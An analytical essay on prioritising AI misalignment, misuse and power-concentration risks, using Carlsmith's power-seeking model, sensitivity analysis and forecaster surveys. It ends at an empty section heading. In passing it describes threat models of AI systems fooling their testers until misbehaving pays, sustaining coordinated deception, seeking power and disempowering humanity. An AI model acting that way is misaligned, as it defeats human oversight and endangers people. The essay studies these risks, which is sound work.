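# Testing AI risk priorities when beliefs are correlated: one estimate at a time or whole worldviews

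## What are the two ways of testing an AI risk estimate?

Discussions of large-scale danger from artificial intelligence usually separate three risks. Misalignment is the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Misuse is the risk that people use AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Power concentration is the risk that a small group uses AI to gain or keep control over a state or the world. Money, staff and political attention are limited, so a funder or a government has to decide, openly or by default, which risk gets the most.

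Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, makes this decision when it awards grants. It helped start the AI safety group Redwood Research and still funds it. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood was one of two main groups OpenAI brought in after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer hub Hugging Face in July 2026. Even so, money granted to Redwood is not available to people who study coups or engineered viruses.

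The choice is harder when no risk is plainly much larger than the others, as in some published estimates. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry to an Open Philanthropy contest, assumed that people build AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) by 2070. On that assumption, it put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at about 12%, half from humans losing control of an AI system and half from other kinds of catastrophe. Because the two halves are equal, a modest revision to either would determine which risk ranks first.

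Funding work against one risk may also increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems pursue the intended goals, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to do something terrible. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

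### Four beliefs behind the ranking

How someone ranks the three risks depends heavily on four beliefs, and people who have studied the subject for years disagree about all of them.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build a capable AI system that pursues the goals its developers intended. The harder it is, the larger the risk from misalignment. For the other two risks, part of the effect is the opposite, because a person who wants to seize power with AI needs AI that obeys. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the research organisation's work on the subject, lists an AI workforce with a singular loyalty to an institution's leaders as one risk factor. If nobody can make AI systems loyal to anyone, seizing power this way becomes impossible, or at least much more dangerous for whoever tries it.

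Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that rapid progress gives society less time to learn from small failures before large ones arrive. Rapid progress can also turn a short lead in time into a large advantage over competitors, which matters for power concentration. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses the speed of AI improvement as a risk factor for a seizure of power. The effect on misuse is less obvious, though defenders would presumably have less time to patch software or stockpile vaccines.

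State competence is how well governments notice and respond to dangers from AI. A competent government can pull a dangerous product off the market, negotiate a treaty and catch criminals, all of which lowers the risk from misalignment and misuse. It is less clear whether competence raises or lowers the risk of power concentration. Working courts and legislatures make a coup harder. But Forethought counts heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage one, and a government that adopts AI quickly and well gives them better tools.

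Misuse potential is how much harm people could do with the AI systems they can get hold of. It directly affects the risk of misuse, and it also affects power concentration because the obvious remedy is to restrict access. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post about a model from the AI company Anthropic, describes how this leaves a small number of private actors to decide who can use a strategically important technology and who can prepare against it. Misuse potential also affects the risk from misalignment. Carlsmith lists biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the means that a misaligned system might use to disempower humans, so AI that makes such weapons easier to build increases the risks from both misuse and misalignment.

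### A model with six parameters

A numerical model makes it easier to see how a change of belief affects an estimate. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, published one in April 2021. He broke the claim that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. (An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.) He then gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier premises are true, so the 40% for premise 3 means 40% if premises 1 and 2 are true. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

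| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
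| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. Carlsmith called his numbers unstable from the start, and he no longer holds them. In a May 2022 note, he raised the total above 10%. In November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built at companies like Anthropic destroys the future of the human species. That claim is broader and has no 2070 deadline. The 2021 values are still useful as a historical example because they are explicit and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

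A parameter is an uncertain quantity that a risk model takes as input, and this model has six. The four beliefs do not match them one to one. Alignment difficulty corresponds mostly to premise 3. Takeoff speed and state competence are not parameters themselves, but they affect premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith's doubts about premise 4 rest partly on "warning shots", early failures that alert people to the danger while it is still small, and on the strong incentives to prevent trillion-dollar accidents. His doubts about premise 5 rest partly on the possibility of a slow takeoff and on the hope that the world will respond effectively after the first disasters.

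Carlsmith's model estimates only the risk from misalignment. It leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong humans, so misuse potential hardly appears in it. A funder who wants to rank misalignment against misuse and power concentration needs comparable estimates for those two risks, and they will depend on some of the same beliefs as the misalignment estimate.

### Changing one estimate

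Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. The baseline is the set of central values from which an analysis starts, here Carlsmith's six numbers. One-at-a-time analysis, also called one-way sensitivity analysis, changes one parameter across its range while the others stay at their baseline values. Tarantola and Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, call it the most popular practice in the sensitivity analysis literature.

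Suppose a critic thinks that alignment is much harder than Carlsmith did and puts premise 3 at 80%. The other five values stay where they are:

0.65 × 0.80 × **0.80** × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.103

The total doubles, from about 5% to about 10%, because doubling any factor doubles the product. A critic who instead halves the probability of premise 3 to 20% gets about 2.6%.

Doing the same for every premise ranks them by importance. If either premise 3 or premise 5 were certain, the total would be 12.8%. The effect is the same for both because both start at 40%. The total would be 7.9% if premise 1 or premise 4 were certain, 6.4% if premise 2 were, and 5.4% if premise 6 were. Analysts often draw such results as a tornado plot, a bar chart with one bar for each parameter. A funder who looked at the chart would conclude that research money should go to finding out how hard alignment is and whether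 failures would grow past the point of control, and that further argument about premise 6 is hardly worth paying for.

### Changing a bundle

The critic may put alignment difficulty at 80% because she thinks that training teaches AI systems to look well behaved, so that tests miss the dangerous ones. She should then also expect fewer useful warning shots, because a system that fools its testers may go on behaving well long after its release, until it can gain something by misbehaving. She may also think that companies in a race cut corners and that governments react late. If so, she would give premise 4 a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and premise 5 too, because she doubts that anyone will correct the failures in time. She disagrees with him about three numbers, for overlapping reasons, so an analyst has to change all three to find out what her view implies.

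Her numbers form a bundle, a full set of parameter values that an analyst changes together because someone holds them together or because they would occur together. Her bundle follows from her worldview, which is her underlying picture of how AI and society work. An optimist's bundle would have low values for premises 3, 4 and 5. He might think that training against visible power-seeking is largely effective, that AI will improve gradually, and that a serious accident would bring product recalls, new laws and international agreements. There is some evidence that real forecasters sort themselves like this, though how far they do is an empirical question.

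Carlsmith's use of conditional probabilities does not solve this problem. His 65% for premise 4 is as high as it is partly because he assumes premise 3 is true, so his own estimate reflects the link between the two. But we cannot infer from it what probability someone who finds premise 3 twice as likely would give premise 4. Carlsmith also warns that people may not properly imagine that the earlier premises are true, and may then treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

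When he used low-end and high-end estimates for the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Reaching the upper figure requires raising several premises at once, since even certainty about one of them leaves the total below 13%. When he instead drew values at random from distributions, the range narrowed a bit, though he noted that this procedure missed certain kinds of correlation. The inputs behind the 40% may not match anyone's worldview. A real person might well rate some premises high and others low, so a set of inputs taken from the top of every range could be as artificial as one with a single value out of line.

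Worldviews affect how people rank risks as well as how large they think a single risk is. Carlsmith wrote in 2025, before joining Anthropic, that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the typical person there seemed to be. He expected this disagreement, along with other possible differences in worldview, to affect how much he would emphasize misalignment relative to threats like AI-powered authoritarianism. This is one person's impression, but funders encounter the same sort of disagreement.

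Open Philanthropy had a "Worldview Investigations" team, which Carlsmith came to lead, to examine the main beliefs behind its priorities. One early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and the team produced separate reports on when advanced AI would arrive, how fast takeoff would be, how much growth it would bring and how likely a catastrophe was. This division makes sense because each question needs its own evidence. The answers then have to be combined, and the two tests differ at that step.

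### Why analysts change one thing at a time

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. They found that 34% used one-at-a-time methods in their sensitivity analysis, while 41% moved several inputs together. The rest used an unclear method or had no sensitivity analysis. Saltelli and colleagues harshly criticize the one-at-a-time method, but the reasons they give for its popularity are mostly sensible. It is intuitive, takes less statistical training than the alternatives, and is less likely to crash a complicated computer model because only one input moves.

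Testing one estimate at a time also takes fewer runs. Testing a low and a high value for each of six parameters takes 12 runs plus the baseline, whereas testing every combination of low, central and high values takes 729. A model like Carlsmith's only multiplies six numbers, so a computer can do all 729 runs almost instantly. The benefit is to the reader, because 13 results fit on one chart that a busy director can read, while 729 are too many to go through.

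Funders probably value testing one estimate at a time mainly because each change in the result has a single cause. Saltelli and colleagues note that when only one input changes, any change in the output must come from that input. This suits funders because grants tend to have narrow targets. A foundation that pays for alignment research wants to know how much that research could change the risk, and it can use a result such as "the total doubles if alignment is twice as likely to be the hard part." If three premises change together and the total quadruples, there is no equally simple way to work out how much each one contributed.

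The one-at-a-time test shows how much the total would change if alignment were harder and nothing else were different, but not whether anything else would be different. The 10% figure combines an 80% chance that alignment is the hard part with Carlsmith's original 40% for failures growing past the point of control, and it is unclear whether anyone holds both views. The test also leaves the ranking of the three risks uncertain, because a person who changes her mind about alignment may also change it about takeoff speed and state competence, which affect her estimates for misuse and power concentration too.

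## Do forecasters' beliefs about AI risk travel together?

The critic who doubled Carlsmith's value for alignment difficulty and then raised two more premises is hypothetical. To find out whether real people's estimates move together like hers, researchers look for correlation between forecasters, the tendency of people who give a high value for one parameter to give a high (or low) value for another. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If r is 1, everyone's pair of answers lies on one rising line, so one answer determines the other. If r is −1, the line falls, and if r is 0, there is no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one answer that goes with variation in the other. For example, an r of 0.3 has a square of 0.09, which leaves 91% of the variation unexplained.

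Ideally, researchers would ask a few hundred people for numerical estimates of alignment difficulty, takeoff speed, state competence and misuse potential, and publish the correlations for all six pairs. None of the studies below did quite that. Some researchers asked people whether they agreed with general statements about AI, and others asked about the size of whole risks. They often published group figures, which don't show how any one person's answers are related.

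### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for clusters of belief among people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements came from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

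Field then drew a network of the statements. A line joins two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25 in absolute value and has a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the answers were unrelated. Two clusters appeared. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree that advanced systems will develop a drive for self-preservation and that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

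Knowledge of the safety literature was also correlated with these views. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. Equally, people who are already worried may be more likely to read about the subject.

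The correlations are real but modest. Field reports coefficients for only two of the nine statements, and the largest is 0.33. One pair with that correlation is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The "too far away" statement correlated significantly with seven of the eight others, far more than chance would produce. But an r of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation, so many respondents must have held one of these views without the other. The reported p-values also imply that only about 80 people answered both questions in a pair. In a sample that size, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.44.

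A few people may account for a good part of the pattern. The safety researchers disagreed with "we can always turn off AIs if they behave badly" much more strongly than the academics did (an average of 1.29 against 2.93). Only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, since their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh. By a rough calculation from the group averages, the gap between those seven and everyone else accounts for about a third of the 0.33 correlation above. Most of the seven had come through the same fellowship in Cambridge.

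Field's survey is also hard to use in a risk model because it collected agreement scores, and a person who "agrees" that AI will remain controllable might mean 60% or 99%. Two of the five statements in the clusters are judgments about the total risk. Someone who thinks we can always turn AI off will naturally conclude that people overstate the danger, so the second belief is a consequence of the first rather than a separate parameter. The other three statements all concern alignment difficulty. Nothing in the survey covers takeoff speed, state competence or misuse, though one respondent wrote, unprompted, that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". It is not obvious where that person belongs on a scale from seeing AI as a tool to seeing it as an agent.

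### From AI to nuclear weapons and engineered viruses

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected probabilities from 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general, and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a year or two away, such as foreign elections. They forecast alone, then in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' views.

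People who gave higher estimates for the risk from AI also gave higher estimates, on average, for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the risk predictions as "highly correlated across topics" but gives no coefficient. We therefore can't tell whether r was closer to 0.5 or 0.9, which matters a lot to anyone modeling the correlation.

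This finding differs from Field's in that it concerns whole risks, two of which need not involve AI. If one person thinks AI and engineered viruses are both ten times as dangerous as her neighbour does, the two still agree about which is worse. So a strong correlation of this kind could make rankings more stable.

The size of the gaps between groups fits the same pattern. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, gave these figures for human extinction by 2100:

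| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The experts were seven or eight times as worried as the superforecasters about both AI and nuclear war. But the AI figure comes from AI experts and the nuclear figure from nuclear experts, so the table does not show that the same people were worried about both.

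Karger pointed to the last row. He had thought the experts might give higher numbers for everything, but they did not for asteroids. This is only partly reassuring, because the long geological record of asteroid impacts leaves little room for personal habit. AI and nuclear extinction have no such record, and a person who tends to write "1%" when she means "very unlikely" will do it for both, which produces a correlation even if her beliefs about the two have nothing in common. A reader commenting on the announcement cited the institute's separate survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when people answered in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used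 to probabilities. That seems right, but nobody in the exchange knew how large the difference was.

The correlation between AI and biological risk has another weakness. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers worried about spreading dangerous information, so they kept the questions about engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them in a short separate survey at the beginning and end. Participants therefore did not work on these numbers as they did on the AI ones. The participants were also an unusual group. Readers of the full report noted in comments on the announcement that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that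 has long worried about both AI and engineered pandemics.

The participants' written arguments come closer to the four beliefs. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who were more worried about AI expected faster progress, saw alignment as a bigger problem and thought humans would keep deploying powerful systems. The less worried expected progress to slow, in some cases because of regulation, were more hopeful about alignment, and thought that laws or collective action would keep people from using risky systems. These two sets of views are much like the pessimist's and optimist's bundles from the previous section. Karger cautioned that research assistants had condensed millions of words to produce this summary. A summary organised around two camps will also tend to leave out people who belong to neither.

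The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Growth and takeoff speed are different things, but an abrupt takeoff would probably push growth above its normal rate. The group that was more worried about AI therefore also took very rapid change more seriously.

### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spend eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned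 participant spent 31.

They began with median estimates of 25% and 0.10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, and ended at 20% and 0.12%. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the reason they stayed so far apart, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the gap to four long-run disagreements:

- how long it will take until AI is far more capable than humans in every relevant domain
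- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how adequately society will respond to the dangers

This is the best evidence that these beliefs are correlated. The second item is close to alignment difficulty, the fourth is a broader version of state competence, and the first is closely related to takeoff speed. All of them help explain why one group was more worried, so the concerned group must generally have held the more worrying view of each. Misuse potential is missing, but the third item comes close to it, because a weapon that could kill everyone would also be dangerous in human hands.

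The participants' dates suggest that the difference over speed was large. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics may expect centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that runs the world, but a late date could also come from someone who expects a fast takeoff and thinks humans will stay in charge throughout, so the dates reflect views on alignment and politics as well as takeoff speed.

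Rosenberg and colleagues also think the groups' worldviews differed on more than AI. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. Each of these starting points would affect several parameters. Someone who expects slow change, for example, will probably expect both a gradual takeoff and more time for governments to react.

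But the way the project recruited people makes these beliefs look more correlated than they are. In a hypothetical population, half the people think alignment is hard and half think it is easy. Independently of that, half think governments are competent and half think they are not. A quarter of the population then holds each combination of views, and the correlation is zero. If a study recruited only the most and least worried people, it would get those who think alignment is hard and governments are incompetent, and those who think alignment is easy and governments are competent. It would leave out the half with mixed views, who are moderately worried, so the two beliefs would be perfectly correlated in the sample.

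Real people's beliefs are less neatly aligned, but selection works in the same direction. Rosenberg and colleagues needed two opposed groups to study disagreement, but the contrast between those groups does not measure correlation among forecasters in general. They report that members within each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely. They also say they do not know how correlated their near-term questions were with one another, and they leave this for later research.

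Their definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count, so a participant could have been extremely worried about power concentration and still have ended up among the sceptics.

### People who do not fit one scale

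The people most and least worried about AI hardly disagree about the near future, though they should disagree about most things if beliefs about AI risk formed a single scale from optimist to pessimist. Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast shorter-run questions, some about AI progress. The organisers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median answers to these questions were mostly similar. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the version in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, likewise reports that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that, even among the experts, people with different views on the cost of computing for the largest AI training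 run did not differ much about risk.

This limits what belongs in a bundle. An analyst who assigns the pessimist a high value for alignment difficulty has no good reason to also assign her unusual forecasts for next year's AI systems. It also means that waiting a few years may not show whose bundle is better. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

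Even the sceptics in the 2023 project gave a median probability of 30% to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group gave 40%. Much of the large gap between the groups' estimates for 2100 therefore reflects disagreement about timing and about which outcomes to include.

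The clearest case against a single scale comes from Carlsmith's own model. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review his report and put their own probabilities on his six premises. He reported the combined results in 2023:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the relevant AI systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
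| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder than building misaligned but attractive systems | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until it disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. They thought alignment was harder than he did but were much less worried overall, so their view of alignment alone would have misled anyone guessing their overall concern. A plausible explanation is that they expected people to notice and correct failures, which is roughly what state competence means, but we can't tell from the numbers alone. Their low estimate for premise 6 has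 a different source. That premise assumes humanity has already lost control, so the estimate is a judgement about how bad that would be.

This comparison is limited because it sets one man against an average, and an average can have a profile that no member of the group shares. Wording also matters a lot. In the same project, superforecasters gave only a 40% chance to AGI by 2070, half of what they gave to Carlsmith's similar-sounding first premise. In the 11-against-11 project, at about the same time, the mostly superforecaster sceptics took the more reassuring view of whether AI systems will acquire dangerous goals. They may have disagreed with the Good Judgment group, or thought that alignment is hard but that the resulting failures will usually be harmless.

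The last row is weak evidence that individual superforecasters' answers moved together to some degree. Multiplying the group's six values gives about 0.2%, but the group's figure for all six premises was 1%. Correlation can produce this kind of gap. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two premises and another gives 10% to each. The average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the two people's own probabilities for both premises together are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The evidence is weak because the same gap could arise if the group's figures are medians, or if some people gave an overall probability without multiplying. Each superforecaster's probabilities are in a public spreadsheet, so someone could check whether their answers are correlated.

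Public arguments about AI do not line up neatly along one dimension either. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on the INSEAD business school's website, uses language models to break debates from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. It attributes disputes about existential risk to different views of whether the behaviour of complex systems is designed or emerges on its own, and disputes about jobs to different views of whether theories about past technologies still apply. A person could easily be pessimistic about one and optimistic about the other. The paper does find a common thread in how limited people think human rationality is. But podcast guests are chosen because they have something striking to say, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often people hold mixed views.

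### Which pairs of beliefs the studies cover

A survey that covers more risks does not necessarily show whether beliefs about them are correlated. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 AI risks, and on average gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. If two risks each average 10%, every expert could have answered 10% for both, or half could have answered 20% and 0% while the other half answered 0% and 20%. In the second case, a funder would face two groups with opposite priorities. Each expert's individual answers are needed to tell which case applies.

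None of the studies above reports a correlation coefficient for any of the six pairs among alignment difficulty, takeoff speed, state competence and misuse potential. For three of the pairs, the studies at least compare groups.

| Pair of beliefs | Has anyone in these studies measured it? | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed | Only as a contrast between two groups chosen because they disagreed | Rosenberg and colleagues: the concerned group took the more worrying view of both |
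| Alignment difficulty and state competence | Only as a contrast between groups, with mixed results | Rosenberg and colleagues: the concerned group took the more worrying view of both. Good Judgment's superforecasters thought alignment harder than Carlsmith did, but expected far less harm to follow |
| Takeoff speed and state competence | Only as a contrast between groups | Rosenberg and colleagues: as above. In the 2022 tournament, the less worried group also gave explosive growth a lower probability, and less worried participants tended to expect more regulation |
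| Alignment difficulty and misuse potential | No | In the 2022 tournament, people who rated AI risk higher also rated biological risk higher, but these are whole risks |
| Takeoff speed and misuse potential | No | None |
| State competence and misuse potential | No | None |

A funder choosing between misalignment and misuse most needs the half of the table that is blank. Some of the other half would be easy to improve. The Forecasting Research Institute has released the anonymized data from its 2023 project, so anyone can check how individual participants' answers correlated within each group of 11, where the effect of choosing opposed groups is weaker. But 11 people are too few to estimate a correlation with any precision, and estimates for misuse potential would probably require a new survey.

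## Does correlation between people show that the facts are linked?

A new survey could fill in the missing pairs of beliefs, but it would only measure correlation between forecasters. A funder also needs to know whether the quantities themselves are linked, meaning that learning one should change one person's estimate of the other.

Suppose a town has two newspapers. Readers of the *Herald* think that the bridge and the tap water are both unsafe, and readers of the *Post* think that both are fine. The two beliefs are almost perfectly correlated across the town, but an engineer who finds a crack in the bridge has learned nothing about the pipes. At most, the crack is a reason to trust the *Herald* more, including on water.

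### Two parts of a covariance

Covariance measures how two quantities move together. It is positive if high values of one tend to come with high values of the other, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation coefficient. The law of total covariance splits it into two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | W)] + Cov(E[X | W], E[Y | W])

Here X and Y are the uncertain quantities. If X is 1 when alignment fails and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value E[X] is the probability that alignment fails. W is the worldview, and averages over W are weighted by how much one trusts each worldview. The left-hand side is the covariance a person should use if she is unsure which worldview is right.

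E[Cov(X, Y | W)] is the covariance between X and Y if a given worldview is right, averaged over all the worldviews. It measures how X and Y are linked in the world, under each worldview's assumptions.

Cov(E[X | W], E[Y | W]) is the covariance between worldviews' estimates for X and their estimates for Y. It is positive if worldviews with a high estimate for X tend to have a high estimate for Y. Surveys of forecasters measure something close to this, but they weight each worldview by how many respondents hold it, which may have little to do with how likely it is to be right.

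For example, a pessimistic forecaster might give 80% to "alignment fails" and 80% to "states fail", meaning that governments do not respond adequately, while an optimistic forecaster might give 20% to each. Both treat the two failures as independent, so each forecaster multiplies their two probabilities to get the probability that both failures happen.

| | Alignment fails | States fail | Both fail |
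|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Optimist | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Equal trust in each | 50% | 50% | 34% |

Averaging the estimates first and then multiplying gives 25% for both failures instead of 34%. The nine-point difference is the second term of the formula. Each forecaster's two estimates are either both 0.3 above or both 0.3 below the average of 0.5, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first term is zero because neither forecaster thinks the failures are linked.

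Now suppose we learn that states have failed. The pessimist thought this four times as likely as the optimist did, so our trust in her should rise from 50% to 80%. The probability that alignment fails then rises from 50% to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. Neither forecaster has changed their estimate for alignment, so the increase comes entirely from our trusting the pessimist more.

This kind of link doesn't help a funder who hopes that one grant will reduce two risks. Both forecasters think that paying to make governments more competent would do nothing for alignment. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same problem with conditional forecasts in general, and so treats causal forecasting as a separate challenge. In its example, people who ask how the economy will do if the Democrats win usually want to know what the victory would cause. Dependence inside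 a worldview isn't always causal either, since two quantities may share a cause, but it concerns AI and governments rather than the reliability of forecasters.

The most direct way to test for a link is to ask one person how learning X would change her estimate for Y. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey of this type with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but this design can detect dependence that a table of correlations between people would miss.

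### Links that people have proposed

The link between takeoff speed and state competence has the clearest mechanism. Legislation and treaties often take years, so if takeoff lasts only a few months, even a capable government may not respond in time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought people could correct failures fairly easily unless takeoff was very sudden or AI systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Causation could also run the other way, because a competent government might slow takeoff.

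The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that coordination may be easier if AGI arrives early, because more companies may catch up with the leaders if it takes longer. It also calls it plausible that less computing power is waiting to be exploited now than will be later, which would make an early takeoff slower and more continuous. But in the 2023 project with 11 people on each side, the group that expected AI to displace humans sooner also expected society to respond worse.

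David Wallace, a philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, suspected that understanding an advanced AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build such a system at all. If he is right, the arrival of advanced AI would be evidence that its builders understand its goals, and people should then lower their estimates of how difficult alignment is. An anonymous reviewer raised a similar possibility. Wallace also doubted that anyone would teach advanced AI its goals with something as crude as training data. Companies now rely heavily on training data and feedback to do this, so the connection he suspected looks weaker than it did in 2021. He could answer that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise will need a different method, but this gets harder to believe as companies train increasingly capable systems in the same way.

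Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and another of the reviewers, thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots or correlates with them, and that there are many ways for suitable ones not to happen. An early accident could push companies to take alignment more seriously, make them more careful about what they deploy and prompt governments to prepare. Without such an accident, several of Carlsmith's premises all become more likely. Neel Nanda's review recommended giving warning shots their own variable, which would let a model represent this common cause explicitly.

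How strong the common cause is depends on what people would do after a warning. Nate Soares, who gave some of the most pessimistic estimates among the reviewers, thought that only a narrow range of AI capability would produce serious but still correctable accidents. He didn't expect an adequate response even if they happened. On his view, learning that a warning shot had occurred should hardly change the later estimates.

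Misuse and misalignment may also be linked. A second anonymous reviewer objected that Carlsmith's framing neglects correlations between existential catastrophes from the two, and added that misuse might itself supply the warning shots. A terrible attack by people using AI could lead to controls that also reduce the later risk from misaligned systems. But if AI makes biological weapons much easier to build, both risks increase. The overall link could be positive or negative depending on which effect is larger, and the reviewers' arguments don't give a way to measure either.

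### Slow takeoff and hard alignment

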